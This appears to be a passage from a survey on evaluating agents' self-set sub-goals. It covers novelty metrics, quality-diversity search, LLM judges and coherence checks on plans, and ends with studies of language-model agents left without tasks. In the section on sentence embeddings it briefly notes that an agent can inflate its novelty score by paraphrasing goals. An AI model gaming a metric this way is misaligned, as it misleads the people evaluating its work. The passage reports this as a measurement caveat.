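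Entropy also doesn't depend on the order of the goals or how similar they are. Agent A scores 1.79 whether it rotates through its six goals or does each one four times in a row. It would get the same score if the six goals were placing a cup on six neighbouring spots on a shelf.

### Filling an archive

The builder needs a map of the possible range to measure how much of it an agent has covered. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that fills in such a map as it searches. MAP-Elites is the best-known form of quality-diversity search, which looks for a large collection of good but different solutions instead of a single best one.

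Suppose the robot needs ways to carry a tray of drinks. The builder chooses a measure of quality, such as the share of the drinks that stays in the glasses, and some features to vary, such as the robot's speed and the height of the tray. Dividing each feature into five ranges gives a grid of 25 cells. The search then works as follows:

1. The robot tries some random ways of carrying the tray, and each goes into the cell that matches its speed and height.
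2. The algorithm picks a filled cell at random and makes a small random change to a copy of its solution.
3. The robot tries the changed version, which may belong in a different cell.
4. The algorithm stores the new version if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. It then returns to step 2.

Coverage is the share of fillable cells that the search has filled. If all 25 cells are fillable and 15 contain a solution, coverage is 60%. Some cells may be physically impossible to fill, and the builder often can't tell these from cells the search has missed. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) also uses the QD-score, which is the sum of the stored solutions' qualities. Fifteen solutions with an average quality of 0.4 give a score of 6, and so do six with a quality of 1, so it is best to report coverage as well.

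The same archive can hold goals instead of solutions, with a cell for each room and type of object and the agent's success rate as the quality. However, the builder's choice of features determines what counts as different. A robot that learned to balance the tray on its head would not count as new if another solution had the same speed and height. Cell size matters too, since 15 solutions can fill at most 60% of a 25-cell grid and 15% of a 100-cell grid.

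High coverage doesn't necessarily mean that a search method is sophisticated. When Mouret and Clune tested four ways of searching for small neural networks, random sampling had the second-highest coverage, after MAP-Elites. The two methods with lower coverage were a search for the single best network and a search that rewarded novelty along with quality.

### Surprise and the noisy TV

An agent can also measure novelty by how badly it predicts what happens next. Burda and colleagues reward it with the squared prediction error:

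r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, φ turns an observation into a list of features, and f predicts the features of the next observation. In familiar places the predictions are accurate and the reward is small, so the agent goes elsewhere. Agents trained with only this reward learned to play many Atari games better than chance.

This reward fails when something is impossible to predict. A television showing random static keeps producing prediction errors, so a curious agent can keep watching it without learning anything more. Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" problem by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that switched to a random channel. With the television, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly than without it, although it sometimes succeeded after long training.

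*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared several measures on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half show a new random picture on every visit. The best possible prediction in the right half is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √(200 × 0.5²) ≈ 7.07 however long the agent trains. The table shows how well the agent could predict the learnable pictures after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

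| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pictures (RND) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar coordinates (RND) | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated minimum | 1.86 |

Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is poor for unfamiliar inputs, so its error works as a rough visit count. The two RND agents ran in the same grid and differed only in the input to RND. The agent using random pictures failed because such pictures always look unfamiliar, while the agent using coordinates, which soon become familiar, did slightly better than random moves.

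The fall in error after one update is a simple measure of learning progress. It avoids most of the problem, but a single random picture gives a noisy estimate. Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain after training, and subtracts this from the current error. A random picture then earns a reward of about 7.07 − 7.07 = 0, while a learnable picture with an error of 3 and an estimated minimum of 0 earns 3. The method worked best here, but random moves are unusually effective in a grid without obstacles, and the researchers haven't tested it in a complex environment.

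Some methods for language-model agents give a novelty bonus when the model's own output is improbable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that novelty should instead be measured against the agent's predictions of how the environment will respond to its actions, because a model can be uncertain about its wording for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. The paper also argues for separating what the agent learned during the task from what it already knew. For example, a robot whose language model was trained on dishwasher manuals can describe a dishwasher correctly without having discovered how it works.

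### When novelty can be learned from

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by combining novelty with learnability. A system produces a sequence of outputs, such as goals, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions:

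- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ > T for which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Under the novelty condition, whenever the observer stops learning, some later outputs will be harder for it to predict. Under the learnability condition, every output is easier to predict the more the observer has seen of what came before it. The table illustrates both conditions with invented prediction errors.

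| Sequence | Error on output 20 after seeing 10 | Error on output 30 after seeing 10 | Error on output 30 after seeing 20 | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady static, once the observer knows its statistics | 7 | 7 | 7 | neither |
| A TV that jumps between unrelated channels | 5 | 7 | 7 | novelty only |
| Skills that build on earlier ones | 5 | 7 | 4 | both |

Steady static fails the novelty condition because its prediction error is high but no longer rising. The channel-hopping TV can meet the condition because the next channel may always be stranger than the earlier ones. Without the learnability condition, the TV would count as an endless source of novelty, even though watching earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one.

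The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a series of aircraft designs, which an engineering student can learn from, a mouse can't understand, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace wouldn't find new. The result also depends on what the observer remembers. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles learns from them until they start to forget the earlier ones, and having read about derivatives won't make the chain rule easier for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is. The observer must also choose the measure of error without knowing the system, because otherwise the measure could ignore the system's outputs and score something else.

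Nobody can tell from a finite log whether the conditions hold for ever, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for a time horizon. For AdA, an agent that practised tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A builder could run a similar check on the household robot by training a predictor on its first 100 goals and measuring the error on goals 101–200 and 201–300. Training the predictor on goals 101–200 as well should then lower its error on goals 201–300.

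Even a system that passes may leave large gaps. Hughes and colleagues point out that amateurs can learn simple strategies that beat re-implementations of the Go program AlphaZero. The program's self-play had produced a long series of novel strategies but had not covered these simple ones.

### Counting new challenges that the agent solves

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, use a measure that is easier to calculate. Their system, an improved version of one called POET, invents obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and trains a walker on each course. They keep a running total of courses that meet two requirements:

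- When the system creates the course, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers trained so far, including retired ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

ANNECS is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. Random changes that produce impossible courses don't raise it, and neither do courses that an existing walker finds easy. For the original POET, the total stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because its courses had only a few hand-written features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Enhanced POET generates its landscapes with a neural network that can grow more complex, and its total was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds.

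Enhanced POET chooses which courses to add using a measure of distance between courses that doesn't rely on a list of obstacles. It tests every walker on each course, ranks them, and rescales the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose three walkers have rescaled ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5) on flat ground. The third comes last because it wastes energy by holding one leg up. On a course full of stumps the raised leg is an advantage, and the ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. A longer flat course would probably keep the original order, so its distance from the first flat course would be 0. This measure produced courses as varied and difficult as the hand-written one did, but it took about 82% more computation.

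For the household robot, a similar total would count the goals it achieved that were within reach but not yet easy when it set them. "Achieved" should mean several successes in a row, since otherwise one lucky coin toss would count as achieving the goal of getting heads. The total would still include goals that nobody wanted achieved.

### Goals written as sentences

Goals expressed in words are harder to compare, because "put the cup in the sink" and "place the mug in the basin" describe the same task with different content words. A measure based on shared words would score the second as new. Such measures also have trouble separating moderately novel texts from very novel ones. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), they were already near their maximum for texts that a language-model judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty.

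A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two sentences is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) uses the average distance over all pairs as its main measure, and also uses the average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour to detect near-duplicates. Suppose an agent writes five versions of "wash the cup" and five of "water the plants", with a distance of 0.02 within each group and 0.8 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.45, which suggests the sub-goals are varied, but the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.02.

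Paraphrases still get a distance above zero, so an agent can raise its novelty score by rewording a goal. Texts with different ideas can also look similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that among pairs of texts that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a cosine above 0.8, a level that might suggest the same idea. The typical cosine for such pairs was about 0.7, against 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A builder therefore needs to know the usual distance between different goals in the same house before deciding that two goals are alike.

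The distinct score from the NoveltyBench benchmark handles paraphrases more directly. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a classifier trained on human judgements groups functionally equivalent outputs, and the score is the number of groups. The robot's 500 sentences might then count as 12 goals.

Another approach is to measure how hard each text is for a language model to predict after it has read the earlier ones. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested this on sets of texts that people had labelled as varied or repetitive. The measure's best correlation with the labels was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for sentence embeddings. On another set of texts, repetitive groups could look varied because they consisted of paraphrases of dramatic endings, which were harder for the model to predict than varied but ordinary endings.

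A fixed list of activity types, such as cleaning, cooking and repairs, makes scores easy to understand and compare. But with 12 types, an agent can't score more than 12 by count or ln 12 ≈ 2.48 by entropy, however inventive it becomes. Its first attempt at music may end up under "other" with everything else the list doesn't cover. Broad types also hide differences, since rinsing a cup and clearing a gutter are both cleaning.

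### Language models as judges of novelty

A language-model judge works without a list and can compare goals by meaning, but its judgments can depend heavily on the prompt. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on research ideas. The novel ideas came from machine-learning conference submissions that reviewers had praised for their originality. The less novel ones came from papers whose originality reviewers had disputed, or from a language model.

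In some cases, judges changed their verdicts on more than half of the pairs when told that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and their accuracy shifted by over 50 percentage points. When judges rated ideas one at a time, removing a warning against rewarding trivial contributions raised GPT-5.4's score on human-written ideas by 10 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little. The researchers used models trained before the papers' submission deadline, so current models may do better.

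Judges also tend to avoid extreme scores. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models mostly gave research ideas a 3 or 4 out of 5 and rarely called one "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.4, similarly favored middle scores. An agent that repeated itself would therefore still get a respectable average. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), judges rated research questions written by language models as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions from real papers because they were broader and less obvious. The judges agreed much more closely with the experts when asked how narrow each question was.

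*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. Across 98 research ideas, its judge's scores differed from those of individual experts by 1.70 points on average, while the experts' scores differed from one another by 1.73. The judge was therefore about as close to an expert as another expert would be, but the experts agreed little among themselves.

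Judges seem more dependable for comparing whole systems than for rating single goals. *One Model, Many Modes* found a correlation of 0.91 between the judge's novelty scores and the embedding scores when both were averaged for each method, but weaker agreement on individual texts. That agreement doesn't prove that either measure matches human opinion. All of these validation studies used research ideas or other texts, so a builder should check a judge again on the agent's own goals.

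### What to report

No single number is enough, but a builder can calculate most of the following from an ordinary log:

- The way goals are described, how far back the record goes, and who or what the observer is. These should stay the same when comparing agents.
- The number of different goals after grouping paraphrases, the effective number, and the share of the commonest goal.
- The average distance from each new goal to its nearest earlier ones, next to the distances for known paraphrases and for goals that people agree are different.
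- Coverage of a published list or grid, with the share of goals that fall under "other".
- A running total of goals that were neither trivial nor out of reach when the agent set them and that it later achieved reliably. If this levels off while the number of different goals keeps rising, the agent may be inventing goals that it can't achieve or that teach it nothing.
- For long runs, a predictor's error on later goals before and after it has seen more of the log.
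- Ratings of a random sample by people who don't know which agent set each goal. If a language model rates the rest, the report should include its prompt and the share of verdicts that change when the wording or order changes.
- The same figures for an agent that picks goals at random, which can do well on entropy and coverage without learning anything.

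## Measuring whether sub-goals are coherent

Coherence is how well the parts of a goal, or a set of sub-goals, fit together and serve the goal above them. A goal can be novel but incoherent. For example, "Fold the napkins neatly, then put them in the dishwasher" would score well on most measures of novelty, but the wash would undo the folding.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether sub-goals are coherent. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) groups coherence with adherence to a plan, while *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) scores a plan's structure separately from its correctness and completeness. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the quality of a plan from whether the agent follows it, since an agent can follow a plan that doesn't answer the request.

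It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Does each goal make sense in itself?
- Do the sub-goals fit one another?
- Do they serve the goal above them?
- Can the agent carry them out?

### Whether a goal makes sense in itself

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied this question using games. They asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. One person's game was to throw a ball at a wall and catch it on the way back. The researchers kept 98 games and translated each by hand into a program. Every program describes what the player should do and how to score it, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone playing to calculate the score.

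The participants' games were mostly coherent, although nobody had asked them to be. For example, people threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls.

To measure this kind of sense, Davidson and colleagues described each game by 89 features. The preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), lists them all. Many are simple checks:

- Does the game use every object it introduces?
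- Does every activity affect the score or the ending?
- Do the activities have any types of object in common?
- How much of what the game asks for has anyone done in the 382 recordings of play?

A game's score is a weighted sum of its features, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) is the list of features and θ the list of weights. The weights come from comparing real games with corrupted ones. To corrupt a game, the system deletes a random part of its program and grows a random replacement that obeys the grammar of the programming language. The result is usually valid but out of place. With 1,024 corrupted versions of each game, there were 100,352 in all. Training minimises

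loss = −ln [ e^f(real) / (e^f(real) + Σ e^f(corrupted)) ]

With a single corrupted version, the loss is 0.69 if the two games score the same and 0.13 if the real one scores 2 points higher. The weights therefore shift towards features that distinguish real games from corrupted ones.

The researchers then used MAP-Elites, the archive-filling search, to generate 2,000 games with high scores. Random generation would have been impractical, since only 11 of about 6.1 million programs drawn at random from the language passed a basic check of 21 features that every human game passed. The human games occupied 47 of the archive's 2,000 cells, so most of the generated games were of kinds that no participant had invented.

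Finally, 100 new participants rated games without knowing where the games came from. They gave 892 ratings, each covering seven qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for four of those qualities.

| Average rating | Human games | Generated, same cells as human games | Generated, new cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
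| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Generated games from the same cells as human games did about as well as the human games, with no statistically significant difference on any of the seven qualities. They also differed from the human games in content. The recordings of play that satisfied some part of a human game overlapped by an average of only 35% with those that satisfied some part of its generated partner.

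Games from new cells were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. In one of them, the player throws golf balls into a bin and also stacks blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin. Both activities are reasonable, but they don't combine into a sensible game.

### Novelty against coherence

These results suggest that coherence gets harder to maintain as goals become less like familiar examples. Part of the reason may be that the score is learned from 98 existing games, so it may penalise unusual combinations even when they work. Games with higher scores were easier to understand and more human-like, but the judges found them less creative. Simple ball-throwing games, which were common among the participants' own games, scored highest. A household robot that chose goals by a score like this might keep proposing familiar ones, such as putting plates away.

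The trade-off may not be inevitable, though. The games from new cells lost clarity, but judges didn't find them any more creative than the human ones. Among the new-cell games alone, judges still understood higher-scoring games better and found them more human-like, with no clear loss of creativity. That comparison covers only 30 games and could have missed a moderate effect, but it leaves open the possibility of making unusual goals more coherent without making them ordinary.

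The study can't settle whether the games are coherent, because nobody rated coherence directly. Human-likeness is only a rough substitute for it, since a sensible goal for a robot may look odd to a person. The judges also agreed little. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.23 for how understandable a game was, 0.15 for how human-like and 0.13 for how creative. They read descriptions that GPT-4 had helped write from the programs, rather than playing the games. The 30 new-cell games represent about 1.5% of the new cells, and the researchers had dropped the ten with the lowest scores, so a typical new game may be worse than the table suggests.

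The features are also specific to one room and one programming language, so a builder would need new examples and features for a kitchen. Some goals may not fit the approach at all, and Davidson and colleagues doubt that "I want to do well in school" has an obvious translation into a program. In the original room, the features do seem to matter. When the researchers removed those that check whether parts of a game have anything in common, the share of generated games in which recorded players had achieved every part fell from 76% to 61%.

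### Whether the sub-goals fit one another

Formal planning languages offer a direct test of whether sub-goals fit together. In PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which hold afterwards. "Load the plates" might require an open dishwasher, which "open the dishwasher" provides. A program can check each step of the plan in order and calculate the share whose preconditions hold at that point.

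The result of a coherence check depends on who writes the preconditions. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), a language model writes a plan and then its preconditions and effects, with an instruction to keep the two consistent. A plan could pass this kind of check because the model left out a precondition that the plan doesn't meet. It is safer to take the preconditions from the environment or from a person who hasn't seen the plan.

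A household agent's sub-goals must also fit the constraints of the house and its owner. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 307 household tasks. For example, an agent asked to get the wrinkles out of a suit may have to do it without an iron, and for an owner who dislikes tools that get very hot. The agent learns about a constraint only when it proposes a plan that breaks it, and then has to revise the plan.

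Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a plan that satisfied every constraint on 91.2% of tasks, and GPT-5 on 89.6%. Language-model judges also rated each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools would be available, whether they would work as intended, whether the plan would accomplish the task and whether it was safe. When a plan also had to average at least 4 on each criterion, Gemini's success rate fell to 34.5% and GPT-5's to 67.8%. Satisfying all the constraints is therefore weak evidence that a plan is good, because an agent asked to remove wrinkles, for example, can avoid every forbidden tool by proposing something that wouldn't remove them.

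### Whether they serve the goal above

Two thought experiments can help test whether sub-goals are coherent. If the agent would not achieve the main goal even when every sub-goal succeeded, something is missing. If it would still achieve the main goal with one sub-goal left out, that sub-goal may be unnecessary. The first test is also worth running on real attempts, because the WebArena-Lite agents sometimes completed every sub-goal and still failed the task.

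Another approach is to compare the agent's plan with a human one. Aghzal and colleagues did this for 104 tasks on live websites. Their main model, GPT-5 nano, wrote one plan in ordinary language and another in PDDL style, with steps such as (filter_by_price "low"). A language model then matched the steps to those in the human plan.

| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps that match one step in the agent's plan | 60.6% | 67.7% |
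| Human steps that match only in part | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps that the agent splits into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing from the agent's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The first four rows divide up the human steps, while the last is a share of the agent's own steps. Both kinds of plan left out very few human steps. They differed mainly in how many steps they added, and the share of steps with no human counterpart was roughly half as large in the formal plans. Human plans averaged 3.0 sub-goals, formal plans 4.4, and plans in ordinary language 5.5. GPT-5 nano is a small model from 2025, so these percentages may not hold for current models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had fewer unmatched steps when they used PDDL.

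### Is a human plan the right standard?

A plan can differ from a human one and still be good. One task was to find the deals at a particular amusement park. The human plan was to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. The formal plan was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals. The human plan has no obvious counterpart to "extract the deals", so a strict comparison would count that step as unnecessary, even though the user had asked for the deals.

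Splitting a sub-goal isn't necessarily a fault. Aghzal and colleagues found that about 70% of splits turned a sub-goal the agent couldn't execute into ones it could. Splitting a sub-goal that was already compact sometimes made things worse.

The strongest evidence against using human plans as the standard comes from the replanning test. After a failure, agents could revise their plan once, using what they had learned about the website. Exact matches with the human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL, yet the agents completed more sub-goals and more tasks. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Agents continuing an old plan were told to list only the remaining steps, so steps they had already finished could count as missing. Even so, a measure that can fall while agents get better at the task shouldn't be the main one.

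The human plans were also partly written by a model. Experts had marked the key points that an agent must reach on each website, GPT-5 nano turned these into sentences, and the researchers corrected the results by hand.

A human plan is still useful as one example of a plan that should work. If an agent's plan lacks a step that several people include, evaluators should find out why. Extra steps in the agent's plan are weaker evidence of a problem. For a goal that the agent invented itself, there may be no human plan to compare it with.

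### Whether the agent can carry them out

To separate execution from planning, Aghzal and colleagues gave their agent the human plans. It completed every sub-goal in only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. It did only slightly worse with the formal plans. Because the agent failed most tasks even with a good plan, they concluded that execution was the larger bottleneck.

Errors on individual sub-goals compound. If failures were independent, an agent that completed 38.5% of three-step plans would succeed at about 73% of sub-goals. At the same rate, it would complete only about 18% of plans with 5.5 steps, though smaller steps are usually easier. The agent's mistakes were often basic. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a web address directly, the page didn't exist 32% of the time.

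Larger models are now much better at execution. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 305 computer tasks with an average of 9.2 sub-goals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%. The tasks are different, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress directly, but execution may no longer be the main problem for builders using a strong model. Running the agent with a plan that people have checked, and then with its own, will show whether planning or execution needs work.

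### Scoring the household robot's plan

Suppose the owner asks the robot to wash the plates and wipe the table, and it proposes the five sub-goals below. The owner tests execution separately by letting the robot try each sub-goal ten times from a suitable starting position. For the last one, that means closing the dishwasher door first.

| Sub-goal | Makes sense in itself | Can start after the steps before it | Serves the main goal | Successes in 10 tries |
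|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Load the plates | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| Fold the napkins neatly and put them in the dishwasher | no | yes | no | 9 |
| Wipe the table | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| Start the dishwasher | yes | no, the door is open | yes | 10 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The four scores average a respectable 0.82, but the plan would fail because the dishwasher won't start with its door open. Even if someone closed the door, the plan has no step for adding detergent. The scores miss that omission because each column covers only the steps in the plan. The builder therefore also needs to ask whether the whole plan would achieve the goal, and should reject it if the answer is no, whatever its scores.

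A human plan, by comparison, is to load the plates, add detergent, wipe the table, then close the door and start the machine. The robot splits the first step in two, leaves out the second, matches the third exactly and covers only part of the fourth, so each of the four categories contains one human step. One of the robot's five steps, the one involving napkins, has no counterpart in the human plan.

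A simpler formula in *AI Agent Systems* compares the two plans position by position. It gives the robot a score of zero because it compares "open the dishwasher" with "load the plates", and every later step is also mismatched. The formula is suitable only when the order and level of detail are fixed.

The last column can mislead too. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026), which scores solutions to geometry problems, reports the average share of sub-goals solved, the share of problems with every sub-goal solved, and the ratio of the second to the first. Suppose someone closes the door at the right moment, the robot carries on after any failure, and failures are independent. The robot would then complete 88% of sub-goals on average but all five in only 49% of runs (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), a ratio of 0.55. The ratio would be 1 if the robot completed either all or none of the sub-goals in each run.

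### How reliable are language-model judges?

The owner filled in the robot's table by hand, but a system that checks thousands of plans will usually need a language model to do it. Language models are better at filling in some columns than others.

The most detailed evidence comes from OSWorld-Pro, which has 67,264 human labels. Wang and colleagues had judges identify the sub-goal each action was aimed at and assess whether that sub-goal was feasible, whether the action made progress towards it and whether the action completed it. The table gives results for the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Scores are out of 100 and give equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers.

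| | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which sub-goal the action was aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the sub-goal was complete | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Whether the action made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the sub-goal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as people at recognising finished sub-goals but much worse at recognising impossible ones. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. Longer reasoning made this worse, since the same model marked 9.7% with reasoning turned off. The researchers suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, because it can be hard to tell an impossible sub-goal from one the agent hasn't yet found a way to reach. An agent that relies on such a judge may keep pursuing an impossible sub-goal, such as finding a menu option that doesn't exist.

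Judges also seem less reliable on plans than on results in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). Agreement between judges and people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for the accuracy of an agent's final output and 0.48 for the soundness of its plan to test an explanation. People also agreed less with one another about those plans. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers experiment planning, the correlation between experts and judges on individual attempts was 0.59 for one comparison and 0.72 for the other, close to the 0.65 between experts. So some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the question, and a better judge wouldn't remove it.

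Giving judges narrower questions helps them catch more errors. Jia and colleagues used separate judges for plan quality, adherence to the plan, logical consistency and several other qualities. Together, these judges caught 95% of the errors that people had marked in a set of agent records, while a single general judge caught at most 55%. These figures leave out false alarms, which several judges could raise more often than one. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a data company that sells its own agent.

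Their judge of plan quality was the least consistent when it scored the same records repeatedly, with an agreement of 0.63. Automatic changes to its prompt raised this to 0.81. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so the builder also needs to compare its judgments with people's. In the web-agent study, manual checks agreed with the judge on 41 of 50 sub-goals and 43 of 50 complete tasks. With only 50 sub-goals checked, the true rate of agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

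*BabelJudge* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need people to label every case. It takes a correct record of an agent's actions, damages a copy in a known way, and asks the judge which is better. This can reveal faults in the judge, such as preferring the longer record or failing to notice a call to a tool that doesn't exist. For the household robot, the builder could start with a plan that works and make several damaged copies: one without the detergent, one that starts the dishwasher before loading it, and one with the napkins added. How often the judge detects each kind of damage shows which of its scores to trust. The judge should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever plan comes first.

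## What happens when the objective is vague or missing

The owner could judge the robot's plan for the plates because the request was clear. "Make the house nicer" gives the owner far less to check a plan against, and if the robot is left alone for a month with no instruction, there is no request to check its plan against. The robot will still choose sub-goals, so something other than the objective must determine which ones.

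### Why a missing reward settles nothing

Suppose the environment's reward is zero at every step. Every sequence of sub-goals then has the same return:

G = 0 + γ·0 + γ²·0 + … = 0

The manager's value estimate for every sub-goal should also be zero, so all sub-goals look equally good. More training doesn't change this, because it only confirms the zeros. A constant reward has the same effect if every episode is equally long. If the agent can end the episode itself, a constant reward of +1 favours continuing for as long as possible and −1 favours stopping at once, neither of which has anything to do with the house.

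The worker's reward doesn't help the manager choose sub-goals, since it only ranks ways of reaching a given one. Rewarding the manager for each sub-goal reached would favour quick ones, such as repeatedly opening and shutting a drawer.

When the objective doesn't settle which sub-goal to pursue, the choice usually depends on a stand-in that the designer added (such as novelty or learning progress), a hint in the prompt, or a habit that a pretrained model picked up from its training data. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a software agent that starts work without being given a task when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy allows inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance. The agent picks its own task, but only from built-in routines for patrolling the system and improving itself, so its designers had already decided what kinds of task were worth doing.

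A vague instruction like "make the house nicer" still rules out some plans, such as smashing the windows. But different interpretations of it can lead to different rankings of the remaining plans. Suppose the robot is considering three plans, and we score each out of 10 under three readings of "nicer".

| Plan | Tidier | More homely | In better repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear every surface into cupboards | 9 | 3 | 4 |
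| B: put out flowers, lamps and family photos | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| C: fix the dripping tap and loose hinges | 5 | 5 | 9 |

From best to worst, the plans rank as follows: A, C, B for tidiness; B, C, A for homeliness; and C, A, B for repair. A better planner would carry out its chosen plan more competently, but its skill wouldn't help it determine which of these criteria the owner has in mind.

If the robot averages the columns, plan C wins with 6.3 points against 5.3 for each of the others. Averaging assumes that the three readings are equally likely and that a point of tidiness is worth as much as a point of repair. If the robot instead puts 60% of the weight on tidiness, 30% on homeliness and 10% on repair, plan A wins by 6.7 to 5.4. A language model may estimate the right weights well, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people like in a house, but its estimate is still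 a guess about this owner.

### A small model repeats familiar exercises

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks. At the start of each run, the agent wrote itself a task, taking into account any message from the user and its notes from earlier runs. It could write and run code, and list, read and write files. In the system prompt, the researchers encouraged it to be curious and explore the files around it.

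When left alone for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs that check for leap years, palindromes, and prime, square, or perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these exercises are common in such models' training data.

The agent's behavior also depended on the prompt and its notes. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. It sometimes set itself the same task again in the next run because it had not recorded finishing it. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save the task, its actions and the outcome together.

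The researchers report only qualitative observations, and they tested a single model with about 4 billion parameters. The model followed detailed instructions reliably but often gave up early on ambiguous ones, so its dull choice of tasks may not be good evidence of what stronger models would choose.

### Three patterns in 18 runs

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six larger models in three runs each. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next. It could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply.

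Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents set up projects and produced things, some ran experiments on themselves, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Runs showing each pattern | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
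| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

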